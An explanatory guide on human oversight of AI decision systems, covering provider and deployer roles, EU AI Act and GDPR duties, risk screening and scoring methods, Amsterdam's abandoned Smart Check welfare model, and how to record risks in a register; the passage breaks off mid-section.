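# Human oversight of AI systems: assessing risks, recording safeguards and handling complaints from the people affected

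## What human oversight involves and who is responsible for it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce harm. Employers use AI systems to sort job applicants, banks use them to score borrowers, and public bodies use them to select benefit claims for checking. A mistake can leave someone without a job, a loan or a month's income. Governments and international bodies increasingly expect the organisations behind these systems to assess and record the risks, give named people the power to supervise and stop the systems, and let the people affected complain and get an answer.

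### Providers, deployers, overseers and affected persons

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer, a hospital or a benefits agency. An overseer is a person whose job is to supervise the system and who has the authority to change or stop what it does. An affected person is anyone whose life, rights or income the system's output affects. Many affected people never use the system. A job applicant, for example, does not see the software that ranked her.

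The terms provider and deployer come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, and an organisation can move from one role to the other. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted and which uses Microsoft's assistant Copilot for its cases, gives an example. If a recruiter has Copilot summarise CVs and then judges each candidate herself, her company remains a deployer. If the recruiting team instead builds an agent that scores and shortlists candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system, meaning one in the categories on which the AI Act places its main duties, among them hiring, credit and public benefits. The company would then take on a provider's obligations because of how its own staff set up a general tool, and it could easily fail to notice.

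A hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 4,000 are irregular because of error or fraud. Its AI system flags 5,000 claims, 3,000 correctly and 2,000 wrongly. A human reviewer then decides whether to stop payment.

| Claims at the invented agency | Irregular | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
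| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The agency is the deployer, the reviewer is the overseer and the claimants are the affected persons. If the agency bought the system, the seller is probably the provider. An agency that built the system and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

The reviewer needs to know that two in every five of this system's flags are wrong. A salesperson could truthfully call the system 97 per cent accurate, because it sorts 97,000 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would still sort 96,000 correctly.

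### How the three tasks depend on each other

A reviewer can know how many flags are wrong only if somebody has worked it out, and providing that figure is the first use of a risk assessment. Without knowing that 2,000 of 5,000 flags are wrong, for example, a reviewer may treat a flag as a finding instead of a reason to open the file. An assessment can also identify which claimants the errors are likely to affect, such as those with irregular wages, so that the reviewer can spend more time on their files.

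Claimants know things that are missing from both the risk assessment, which covers only what people could foresee, and the file the reviewer works from. If an agency counts the same wage twice and stops a woman's payment, she can spot the error from her payslip, but the reviewer sees two entries that look genuine. If several people make the same complaint, the agency has found a fault that its assessment and reviewer both missed. It can then correct the assessment and change what the reviewer looks for.

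However, complaints also leave some errors undetected. In the invented agency, the 2,000 people who were wrongly flagged have good reason to complain if the reviewer stops their money, but nobody will complain about the 1,000 irregular claims that the system missed. To judge its system, the agency would therefore also have to check some unflagged claims.

A complaint achieves little unless it reaches someone with the authority to reverse the decision. The agency also learns nothing from a reviewer's override (a decision that departs from the system's output) unless someone records it and looks for patterns.

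### A working definition

A 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, produced a fuller definition of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity by people who aim to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The work often spreads across an organisation, and technology may support it. Oversight is effective when it makes harms less likely and less severe.

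*Deliberate* means that somebody has assigned the work. A caseworker who happens to notice an odd flag is helpful, but she becomes an overseer only when her employer designates her, trains her and gives her a position in the organisation from which she can act. An overseer can also have other work. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool can also be the person who overrules it. Formal assignment can still go wrong. In a hiring case with two designated overseers, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

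That risk comes with the second element, *distributed*. An operator may watch single outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases, developers follow the system's behaviour over months, and a compliance officer checks that these people talk to each other. Some faults can't be seen from any one of these positions. The reviewer at the invented agency, who opens one file at a time, could handle every case carefully and still not notice that wrong flags cluster in one district. The agency has to assign someone to check the totals.

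To *monitor* a system is to observe its behaviour and outputs and compare them with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. If the invented agency has not decided what share of wrong flags it will tolerate, its reviewer cannot tell whether a month's errors are cause for alarm.

Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, passing a decision upwards, or having the system retrained or redesigned. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. An organisation that meets neither condition can still name an overseer, who is then blamed for harms she could not have prevented.

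*Effective* is the hardest element to satisfy, and Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the overseer has to find wrong outputs among right ones and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the overseer corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that the combined result is better than either the person or the system would achieve alone.

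The invented agency's figures show why a person's presence is not evidence of effective oversight. A reviewer who confirms all 5,000 flags stops 2,000 payments wrongly, as the system would have done without her. If she rejects all 5,000, no claimant loses money by mistake, but the agency pays all 4,000 irregular claims, as it would without the system. She would achieve error detection by finding many of the 2,000 wrong flags, and synergy by doing so without also releasing many of the 3,000 claims that the system had flagged correctly.

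Gaube and colleagues do not specify in their definition how much reduction in risk is "sufficient". Probably no general definition could, because an error rate that is acceptable when sorting parcels is too high when deciding whether to stop someone's income. They tested a template based on their framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it revealed unclear responsibilities. They did not measure whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

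### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Writers often describe human oversight by the person's role in relation to the system. The European Commission's expert group on AI set out three such roles in its 2019 ethics guidelines, though usage varies.

A human *in the loop* takes part in each decision, and nothing happens until she acts. For example, a bank's software may recommend whether to grant a loan, but no letter goes out until a loan officer has approved it. A human *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. Banks often block suspicious card payments this way. The software blocks a payment within seconds, too fast for anyone to approve it, while an analyst monitors the blocks and can lift one or suspend the rule behind it. A human *in command* decides whether, when and for what purpose to use the system. A head teacher is in command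 when she allows essay-marking software for homework, forbids it for final examinations and withdraws it after a bad term, even if she never looks at a mark.

People can have different oversight roles in the same system. At the invented agency, the reviewer is in the loop for the 5,000 flagged claims, because payment stops only if she decides to stop it, but she is not in the loop for the other 95,000. The director, who could end the use of the system, is in command. None of the three labels guarantees good oversight. A loan officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is in the loop but does not affect the decisions, and an analyst on the loop may respond too late to help the traveller whose card no longer works.

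### Which rules create the duties, and whether they bind

The EU AI Act is binding law that covers both assessment and oversight. Its Article 14 requires that people oversee high-risk systems. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for uses such as hiring and benefits were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

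| Date | What applies under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty on providers and deployers concerning staff knowledge of AI (softened in July 2026) |
| 2 August 2026 | General start of the Act, including duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
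| 2 August 2030 | Last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, older systems included |

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start whether or not the standards are finished. The Commission had proposed tying the dates to the readiness of the standards, but legislators dropped that idea, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains.

The Act is more lenient towards systems already in use. It applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only once the system's design changes significantly. The European Union counts from the first unit of a given type and model, so a provider can keep selling an unchanged product after that date. CMS calls this "a strategically valuable opportunity" for business, but someone rejected in 2029 by an old, unchanged hiring tool may find that the Act never required anyone to oversee it. For public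 authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If the invented agency were in the EU and had its system running before December 2027, it could put off complying until then by leaving the design unchanged.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge that staff, including overseers, need to work with AI systems sensibly. Since the amendment, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer can therefore meet this duty with a reasonable training programme and still have a reviewer who does not understand the flags she reviews.

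Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. Because Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, the invented agency can argue that its reviewer takes the decision, but that argument weakens each time she confirms a flag without opening the file. The EU did not change the GDPR when it amended the AI Act. In July 2026, changes to the GDPR were going through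 a separate legislative process, according to Paul, Weiss.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI. The treaty is addressed to states and requires each party to adopt laws or other measures to give effect to it (Council of Europe, 2024). Its articles on oversight, remedies, procedural safeguards and risk management cover all three tasks. The treaty does not bind anyone yet. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three member states must still ratify the treaty. Even when it takes effect, it may add little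 for companies in the EU, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private organisations through the AI Act.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, chose voluntary guidance. It published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, by the account of the law firm Freshfields. Due diligence here means the process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for the harm it may do. The OECD divides it into six steps:

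1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms.
3. Stop, prevent and mitigate them.
4. Track what the company has done and whether it worked.
5. Communicate how the company deals with harms.
6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in it, when appropriate.

The OECD suggests that companies carry out the steps simultaneously and repeatedly, and its detailed advice links the three tasks much as the invented agency would have to. When companies assess risks, they should use complaints as a source of information and review how people will oversee the system's output. They should also look for risks that earlier rounds missed when they track results.

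The OECD also sets out who is responsible when both provider and deployer are involved in a harm. A company that causes harm should stop it and remedy it. One that contributes should end its contribution and remedy its share, and one with only a business link to the harm should use its influence over the company responsible. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a firm sells software for monitoring workers to a warehouse operator with a record of unlawful union-busting, and the operator uses it to dismiss people it believes are organising a union. Although the operator carried out the dismissals, the seller is still responsible for contributing to the harm, because it designed a product whose intended use was likely to cause harm, did not include sufficient safeguards and sold it to a customer with that history.

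The guidance has two limitations. It is written for companies, especially multinational ones, so a public body like the invented agency is not its main audience, although the firm that sold the agency its system may well be. It also has no complete list of risks, which OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for a stronger text, called a serious gap. The OECD left the list open on purpose so that the guidance would not go out of date, and it expects each company to identify its own priority risks.

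## Deciding which systems to assess and judging their risks

An organisation has to know which AI systems it uses before it can rank their risks. Staff may sign up for tools themselves, and suppliers add AI features to software the organisation bought years ago. The work therefore starts with an inventory of every system in use. Someone then screens each system with a short questionnaire, and those that raise concern get a full assessment. The organisation repeats the exercise when a system or its use changes.

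### Listing and screening systems

An inventory entry should state, in terms an outsider can understand, what the system does, who supplied it, who in the organisation is responsible for it, whose cases it affects, what data it uses and what staff do with its output. The inventory should also include simple tools. Amsterdam and Leiden used a "Fraud Scorecard" that rated welfare applicants by education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Such a scorecard can lead to an investigator visiting someone's home, whether or not it legally counts as AI.

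In the Netherlands, public bodies publish entries of this kind in the national Algorithm Register. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, a tool for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, is titled *Researchworthiness*, a machine translation of "worth investigating". It covers the tool's purpose, data, human checks and impact assessments, and lists the tool as out of use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the tool, but left in the claim that the model picks out applications better than staff do, although it had not done so in the city's own trial.

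For screening, an organisation can adapt the opening stage of the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA. A short version might ask:

- Does the output affect anyone's income, work, home, health, education or liberty?
- Does the system score, rank or flag individual people?
- Would some of those people, such as children or people in debt, find it hard to recover from a mistake?
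- Do staff act on the output before anyone has checked it against other evidence?
- Could the system harm someone who never finds out about it?
- Is the error rate unknown, either overall or for particular groups?

Under a cautious rule, a single "yes" or "don't know" leads to a full assessment, and anyone who answers "no" to every question signs the form and gives reasons. The invented benefits agency's flagging system would need a full assessment on the first question alone. Software that sorts the agency's post by department would probably not need one, unless it often sent letters with a payment deadline to the wrong place.

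A new software version, data source or group of claimants is reason to screen a system again, and so is a new use for the same output. If the invented agency began to suspend payments as soon as the system raised a flag, before the reviewer had looked at the case, the software would be the same but an error would do a claimant much more harm. Conditions outside the organisation also change, so it is sensible to set a fixed review date as well.

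### How the EU classifies systems

The AI Act has its own classification, which decides whether the legal duties for high-risk systems apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain it. They appeared on 19 May after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026).

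An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The second is that its use appears on a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services such as benefits and credit.

Which systems to assess and how risky they are both depend on the intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider cannot exclude a use just by adding a line to the terms of service. If its advertising shows its general assistant ranking job applicants, a clause forbidding hiring decisions will not keep the assistant out of the high-risk category. Nor can a provider avoid that category by splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately, because the European Commission would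 assess them together.

Adding a human reviewer does not remove high-risk status either. The Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. Software that assesses whether people qualify for sickness benefit still does so when a caseworker signs the decision letter. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if adding a reviewer removed that status, a provider could avoid all the high-risk duties by promising to meet one of them.

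A system is exempt from the list of uses if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission interprets all four exemptions narrowly, and its examples from benefits offices show which systems it would and would not exempt.

| What the system does | Status in the draft | Reason |
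|---|---|---|
| Flags applications for possible fraud, which a caseworker then investigates | High-risk | The flag itself can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about one applicant's case | High-risk | The answers shape the decision |
| Retrieves facts for a caseworker, such as an applicant's age | Exempt | It does not evaluate the facts |
| Translates applications | Exempt | Translation does not decide eligibility |
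| Suggests which office should handle an application | Outside the listed use | It does not evaluate eligibility |

The system in the top row is almost identical to the invented agency's. Its provider could not use an exemption, because none is available to systems that profile people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability, economic situation or behaviour.

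Human involvement still plays a small role in the exemptions, because it can help show that a task is only procedural or preparatory. For example, the Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption therefore depends on the caseworker's review, which the provider does not control. A caseworker with forty files may read only the summary, and someone could then lose a benefit because of an omission in it.

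Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They have to document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the duties. The Commission encourages deployers to look a system up in the database before buying it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final text by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Providers also lack most of the technical standards they expected. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

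The legal list leaves out some serious harms, so an organisation should not use it as its own screening test. For instance, the Commission does not count tax remission as a public benefit. A tool that wrongly flags poor households' remission claims would therefore fall outside the benefits category, yet it could hurt those households as much as a tool that stops their housing benefit.

### Three methods for a full assessment

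Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. As enacted in 2024, it covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover most private employers, so a retailer can use a high-risk hiring tool without an Article 27 assessment, although other duties apply to the retailer. The requirement takes effect in December 2027, along with the other duties for listed uses. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire that deployers would fill in.

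HUDERIA is voluntary guidance for public and private bodies, separate from the Council of Europe's treaty. It has four elements. The context-based risk analysis covers the system's purpose, design and surroundings, and includes an early judgment on whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. In stakeholder engagement, assessors check their view of the harms against what affected people know. The third element is the risk and impact assessment itself, and the fourth is a mitigation plan, which includes access to remedies and later reviews. Organisations may change the order or use only some elements. This flexibility makes HUDERIA easier to adopt, but it also lets an organisation skip the awkward parts and still say that it used the method.

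Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. Its questions, about a hundred in all, cover matters such as the decision, the data, the people affected and how long any harm would last. The answers are scored for risk and for mitigation. The risk score is converted to a percentage and divided into four equal bands, from level I for brief and reversible effects to level IV for irreversible ones. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score.

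The deduction for well-documented mitigation can remove the requirement for a human decision-maker. A system that scores 58 per cent belongs at level III, where a person must make the final decision. With the deduction, it drops to level II, where the system may decide without direct human involvement.

| | Article 27 | HUDERIA | Canada's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Public bodies and some companies in the EU, by law | Anyone, voluntarily | Federal departments, by government directive |
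| What it asks | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; who could suffer harm; how people will oversee it; what happens if harm occurs | How the system's setting, design and use could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fixed questions about risk and mitigation |
| What it produces | A completed questionnaire that goes to the supervisory authority | An account of possible impacts and a mitigation plan | A published score and level, with duties attached |
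| Part played by affected people | Optional | A separate element | Questions about consultation |

For the invented agency, Canada's method would give the quickest answer about what to do next, and HUDERIA would be the most likely to lead it to ask whether it should use AI. An Article 27 assessment could be anything from a serious inquiry to a form-filling exercise, depending on who completes it. The agency could share material between this assessment and the impact assessment that EU data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from Catalonia, is 64 pages long, which is a good reason to screen systems before assessing them.

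### Judging severity and likelihood

In HUDERIA, the severity of a harm combines its scale (how grave it is for each person), its scope (how many people it affects) and its reversibility (how fully those people can be restored to their earlier situation). Assessors judge the probability of the harm separately.

Suppose the reviewer at the invented agency confirms every wrong flag, each flag concerns a different household, and each household loses 300 euros a week for six weeks before the agency corrects the mistake. The scale of the harm is 1,800 euros per household and its scope is 2,000 households, so the agency wrongly withholds 3.6 million euros in total.

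Reversibility is harder to judge. The agency can repay the money, but it cannot undo an eviction or six weeks of skipped meals. A household with savings might recover fully on the day it is repaid, while one without savings might still be paying interest on debt a year later. The agency's files may not show which households have savings, so the assessors would have to ask.

The likelihood depends on whose risk the assessors are describing. Of the 96,000 claims that are in order, the system wrongly flags 2,000, so an honest claimant has about a 2.1 per cent chance of a wrong flag. The director needs this figure when she decides whether to use the system. The reviewer sees only flagged claims, so she still needs to know that two in five flags are wrong.

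Averages can also hide who bears the harm. If a minority forms 20 per cent of the invented agency's claimants but receives 800 of the 2,000 wrong flags, 4 per cent of its members are wrongly flagged (800 of 20,000), compared with 1.5 per cent of everyone else (1,200 of 80,000). The minority's share of the withheld money is 1.44 million euros. An assessment that reported only the overall rate of 2 per cent would miss the difference between the two groups.

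For most risks, assessors don't have exact counts before launch, so they have to estimate likelihood from tests, similar systems elsewhere and the error rate of the process the system will replace. Where they have no evidence, "unknown" is a more useful entry than "low" because it prompts someone to find out. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, from which HUDERIA takes its idea of severity, an organisation that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the gravest and least reversible. A small chance that someone loses her home may therefore deserve attention before a large chance that a letter arrives late.

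### Whether harms to rights can be scored

Specialists disagree about how far to turn these judgments into numbers. Canada adds up points across very different kinds of harm. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). A method for EU-funded researchers uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right but rules out numerical scores and any averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). This is apparently the method in Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a note from the European Commission's research department with a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance.

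There is a strong case against averaging. If the invented agency protects claimants' data well, its good privacy score would partly cancel its bad score for income, even though data protection does nothing for a household whose rent money the agency has stopped. Multiplication causes a different problem. Many organisations number their levels from 1 to 4 and multiply likelihood by severity, which gives an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 4) the same score as a near-certain nuisance (4 × 1). The numbers are only ranks, so level 4 is not necessarily four times as bad as level 1.

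Scores have practical advantages, though. They help an organisation with fifty systems decide which to examine first. Fixed points also make it harder for a manager to call a favourite project "medium" without explanation, and they let a government attach duties to scores automatically, as Canada does. Words such as "high" and "low" are no more objective than numbers, and two assessors can mean different things by them.

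The two sides differ less than they seem to, since four ordered levels are already a rough score. It seems reasonable to use scores to decide which systems to assess first, and to consider each right separately when deciding whether a harm is acceptable. Where assessors have actual figures, such as 2,000 households and 1,800 euros, they should write them beside the rating so that others can challenge it. The results then go into the risk register, the running record of each risk and what the organisation does about it.

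### Involving the people affected

Article 27 does not oblige deployers to consult anyone, though the Act's preamble suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. In HUDERIA, engagement is meant to establish who could suffer harm and whether the expected harms and proposed measures are realistic.

Claimants' knowledge is useful before a system is launched as well as in complaints. At the invented agency, a claimant who is paid every four weeks could point out that she receives thirteen wage payments a year, so one month includes two payments and her income appears to double. The agency could then correct the rule before it stopped anyone's money.

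The best time to ask claimants about a proposed system is before the organisation signs a contract or builds anything, when it can still easily drop the idea. It should consult the same people again when it has test results, and once more after launch. Claimants will need the proposal explained in plain language, including how often the system is wrong and what happens to someone it flags. Many will also need to be paid for their time, or only those who can afford to attend will take part.

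Consultation has influence if it can change the outcome. An auditor can check this by comparing the plan before and after consultation, and by looking for a written answer to each objection the organisation rejected. A list of meetings is very weak evidence of influence. If the organisation had already settled the purpose, supplier and launch date, the people consulted could affect only details, and the organisation should tell them so. Influence need not mean a veto, since an advisory group may not represent everyone affected and, in a public body, elected politicians have to answer for the decision.

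### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried most of these measures together. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, when a scandal broke over the national government's use of an algorithm in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could use such a model fairly. It later gave versions of the model and test results to MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, which published a joint investigation. The Pulitzer Center republished it.

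Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Smart Check was to take over the initial selection, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city estimated that this would save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

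The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

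One employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third, in a different department, made the decision. Staff received training and written instructions on avoiding automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The city completed assessments of data protection, human rights and AI risks. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

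The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, first heard of the city's plan to check applicants by algorithm in the autumn of 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. After the council's comments, the city cut the number of variables and removed age. The council still called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that checking every applicant by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal.

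The claimants influenced the design, but they mainly objected to the project's purpose, and better variables could not resolve that objection. The elected city council had even less influence, as its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

The bias tests were unusually thorough. In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of past applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

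The apparent size of the bias depends on the measure used. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of bias for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
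| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who merited no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who had done nothing to merit investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. Judging from the figures, the gap widens because about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in these data counted as worth investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch ones, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. In the last row, by contrast, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

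A system that makes mistakes cannot satisfy all these measures at once when the groups really differ in how often their applications merit investigation. The invented agency could face this problem if, for example, 2,000 of its 5,000 flags concerned the minority and 800 of those were wrong, while 1,200 of the other 3,000 were wrong. In both groups 40 per cent of flags would be mistaken, so the agency could truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable. But minority claimants would be wrongly flagged at a rate of 4 per cent, and everyone else at 1.5 per cent. Choosing between these measures means deciding who should bear the errors, and assessors should record who made that decision and why.

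Amsterdam tried to correct its model by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, the city gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not. The gap by nationality almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. But Lighthouse Reports found that other gaps grew. Full-time parents, already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, fared worse than before. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the correction might leave hard-to-detect unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

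In the tests, the new model also seemed more accurate than caseworkers. Encouraged by the results, the city began using it on live applications in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 through it. Sources differ on the months and, more importantly, on the model's role. According to the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the old selection process. If Lighthouse is right, the pilot lacked its most important control group, because the city could no longer compare the two processes on the same cases.

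The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others.

The training data plausibly account for part of the failure, although nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of those cases counted as worth investigating. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applications. A model trained on such a sample will overestimate how many applications are worth investigating, so the 0.56 threshold was probably too low. Raising it could have reduced the number of flags.

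In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to De Koning, the city could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate. De Koning and others had wanted about twelve more months to improve it, but Groot Wassink thought he could not justify continuing with a model that had shown such bias. The city put the cost at roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

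The assessments and approvals had not predicted the result. The city discovered it by measuring what happened to real applicants, and limited the harm by keeping the trial short and giving someone the authority to end it. The trial still exposed some people to needless investigation, as the Participation Council had feared.

Selection remained unfair after Amsterdam stopped the system, because the work went back to caseworkers whom the city's own tests had found to be biased. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 investigation.

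## Recording risks and the measures taken against them

An assessment is useful later only if the organisation records what it promised to do and how to check whether it worked. Many risk registers do not record enough to allow this. For example, the entry "wrong flags: medium risk, human review in place" gives no way to tell whether the reviewer catches every mistake or none.

### What an entry contains

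The invented benefits agency has added human review to its flagging system and does not yet know how well it works. A complete register entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry of 1 March |
|---|---|
| Risk | The system flags a claim that is in order, and the agency stops the payment |
| Who bears it | Up to 2,000 claimants a year and their households, 800 of them from one minority |
| Severity | About 1,800 euros per household over six weeks, with possible debt or eviction |
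| Mitigation | A reviewer opens every flagged file and decides before any payment stops |
| Owner | Head of claims review |
| Target | Fewer than 500 wrongly stopped payments a year |
| Test | The reviewer decides flagged files whose correct outcome is already known. She passes if she confirms fewer than 25 per cent of the wrong flags. The test also counts the correct flags she releases |
| Test due | 1 June |
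| Result | None yet |
| Residual risk | Unproven, so assume 2,000 a year |
| Accepted by | The director, until 15 June only (signed and dated) |
| If the test fails | The agency keeps paying flagged claimants while it investigates |
| Next review | 15 June, or sooner if the software, the data or the number of reviewers changes |

To meet the target, the reviewer must catch more than 1,500 of the 2,000 wrong flags, or over three-quarters. The agency should record this threshold before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to call whatever she achieved sufficient. It also needs to count the correct flags she releases, since a reviewer who released every claim would meet the threshold.

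Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. The agency should not enter 500 wrongly stopped payments a year there in March, because that figure is still only a hope. At 2,000 a year, it could wrongly stop about 500 payments in the three months before the test, as many as it means to allow in a year. The director's signature covers that possibility, and once she sees the figure she may prefer to keep paying flagged claimants until the test result is in.

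The owner and the person who accepts the risk should be different people. The head of claims review has to find the reviewers and arrange the test, so she would be judging her own work if she also decided whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

Human review also needs staff. The invented agency's 5,000 flags a year come to about twenty files every working day. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the agency lost half its reviewers, the mitigation field could stay the same while the protection disappeared, so a change in staffing triggers a review of the entry.

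### Design first, then controls, then information

Article 9 of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The European Commission's online text of *Article 9* puts the possible measures in order:

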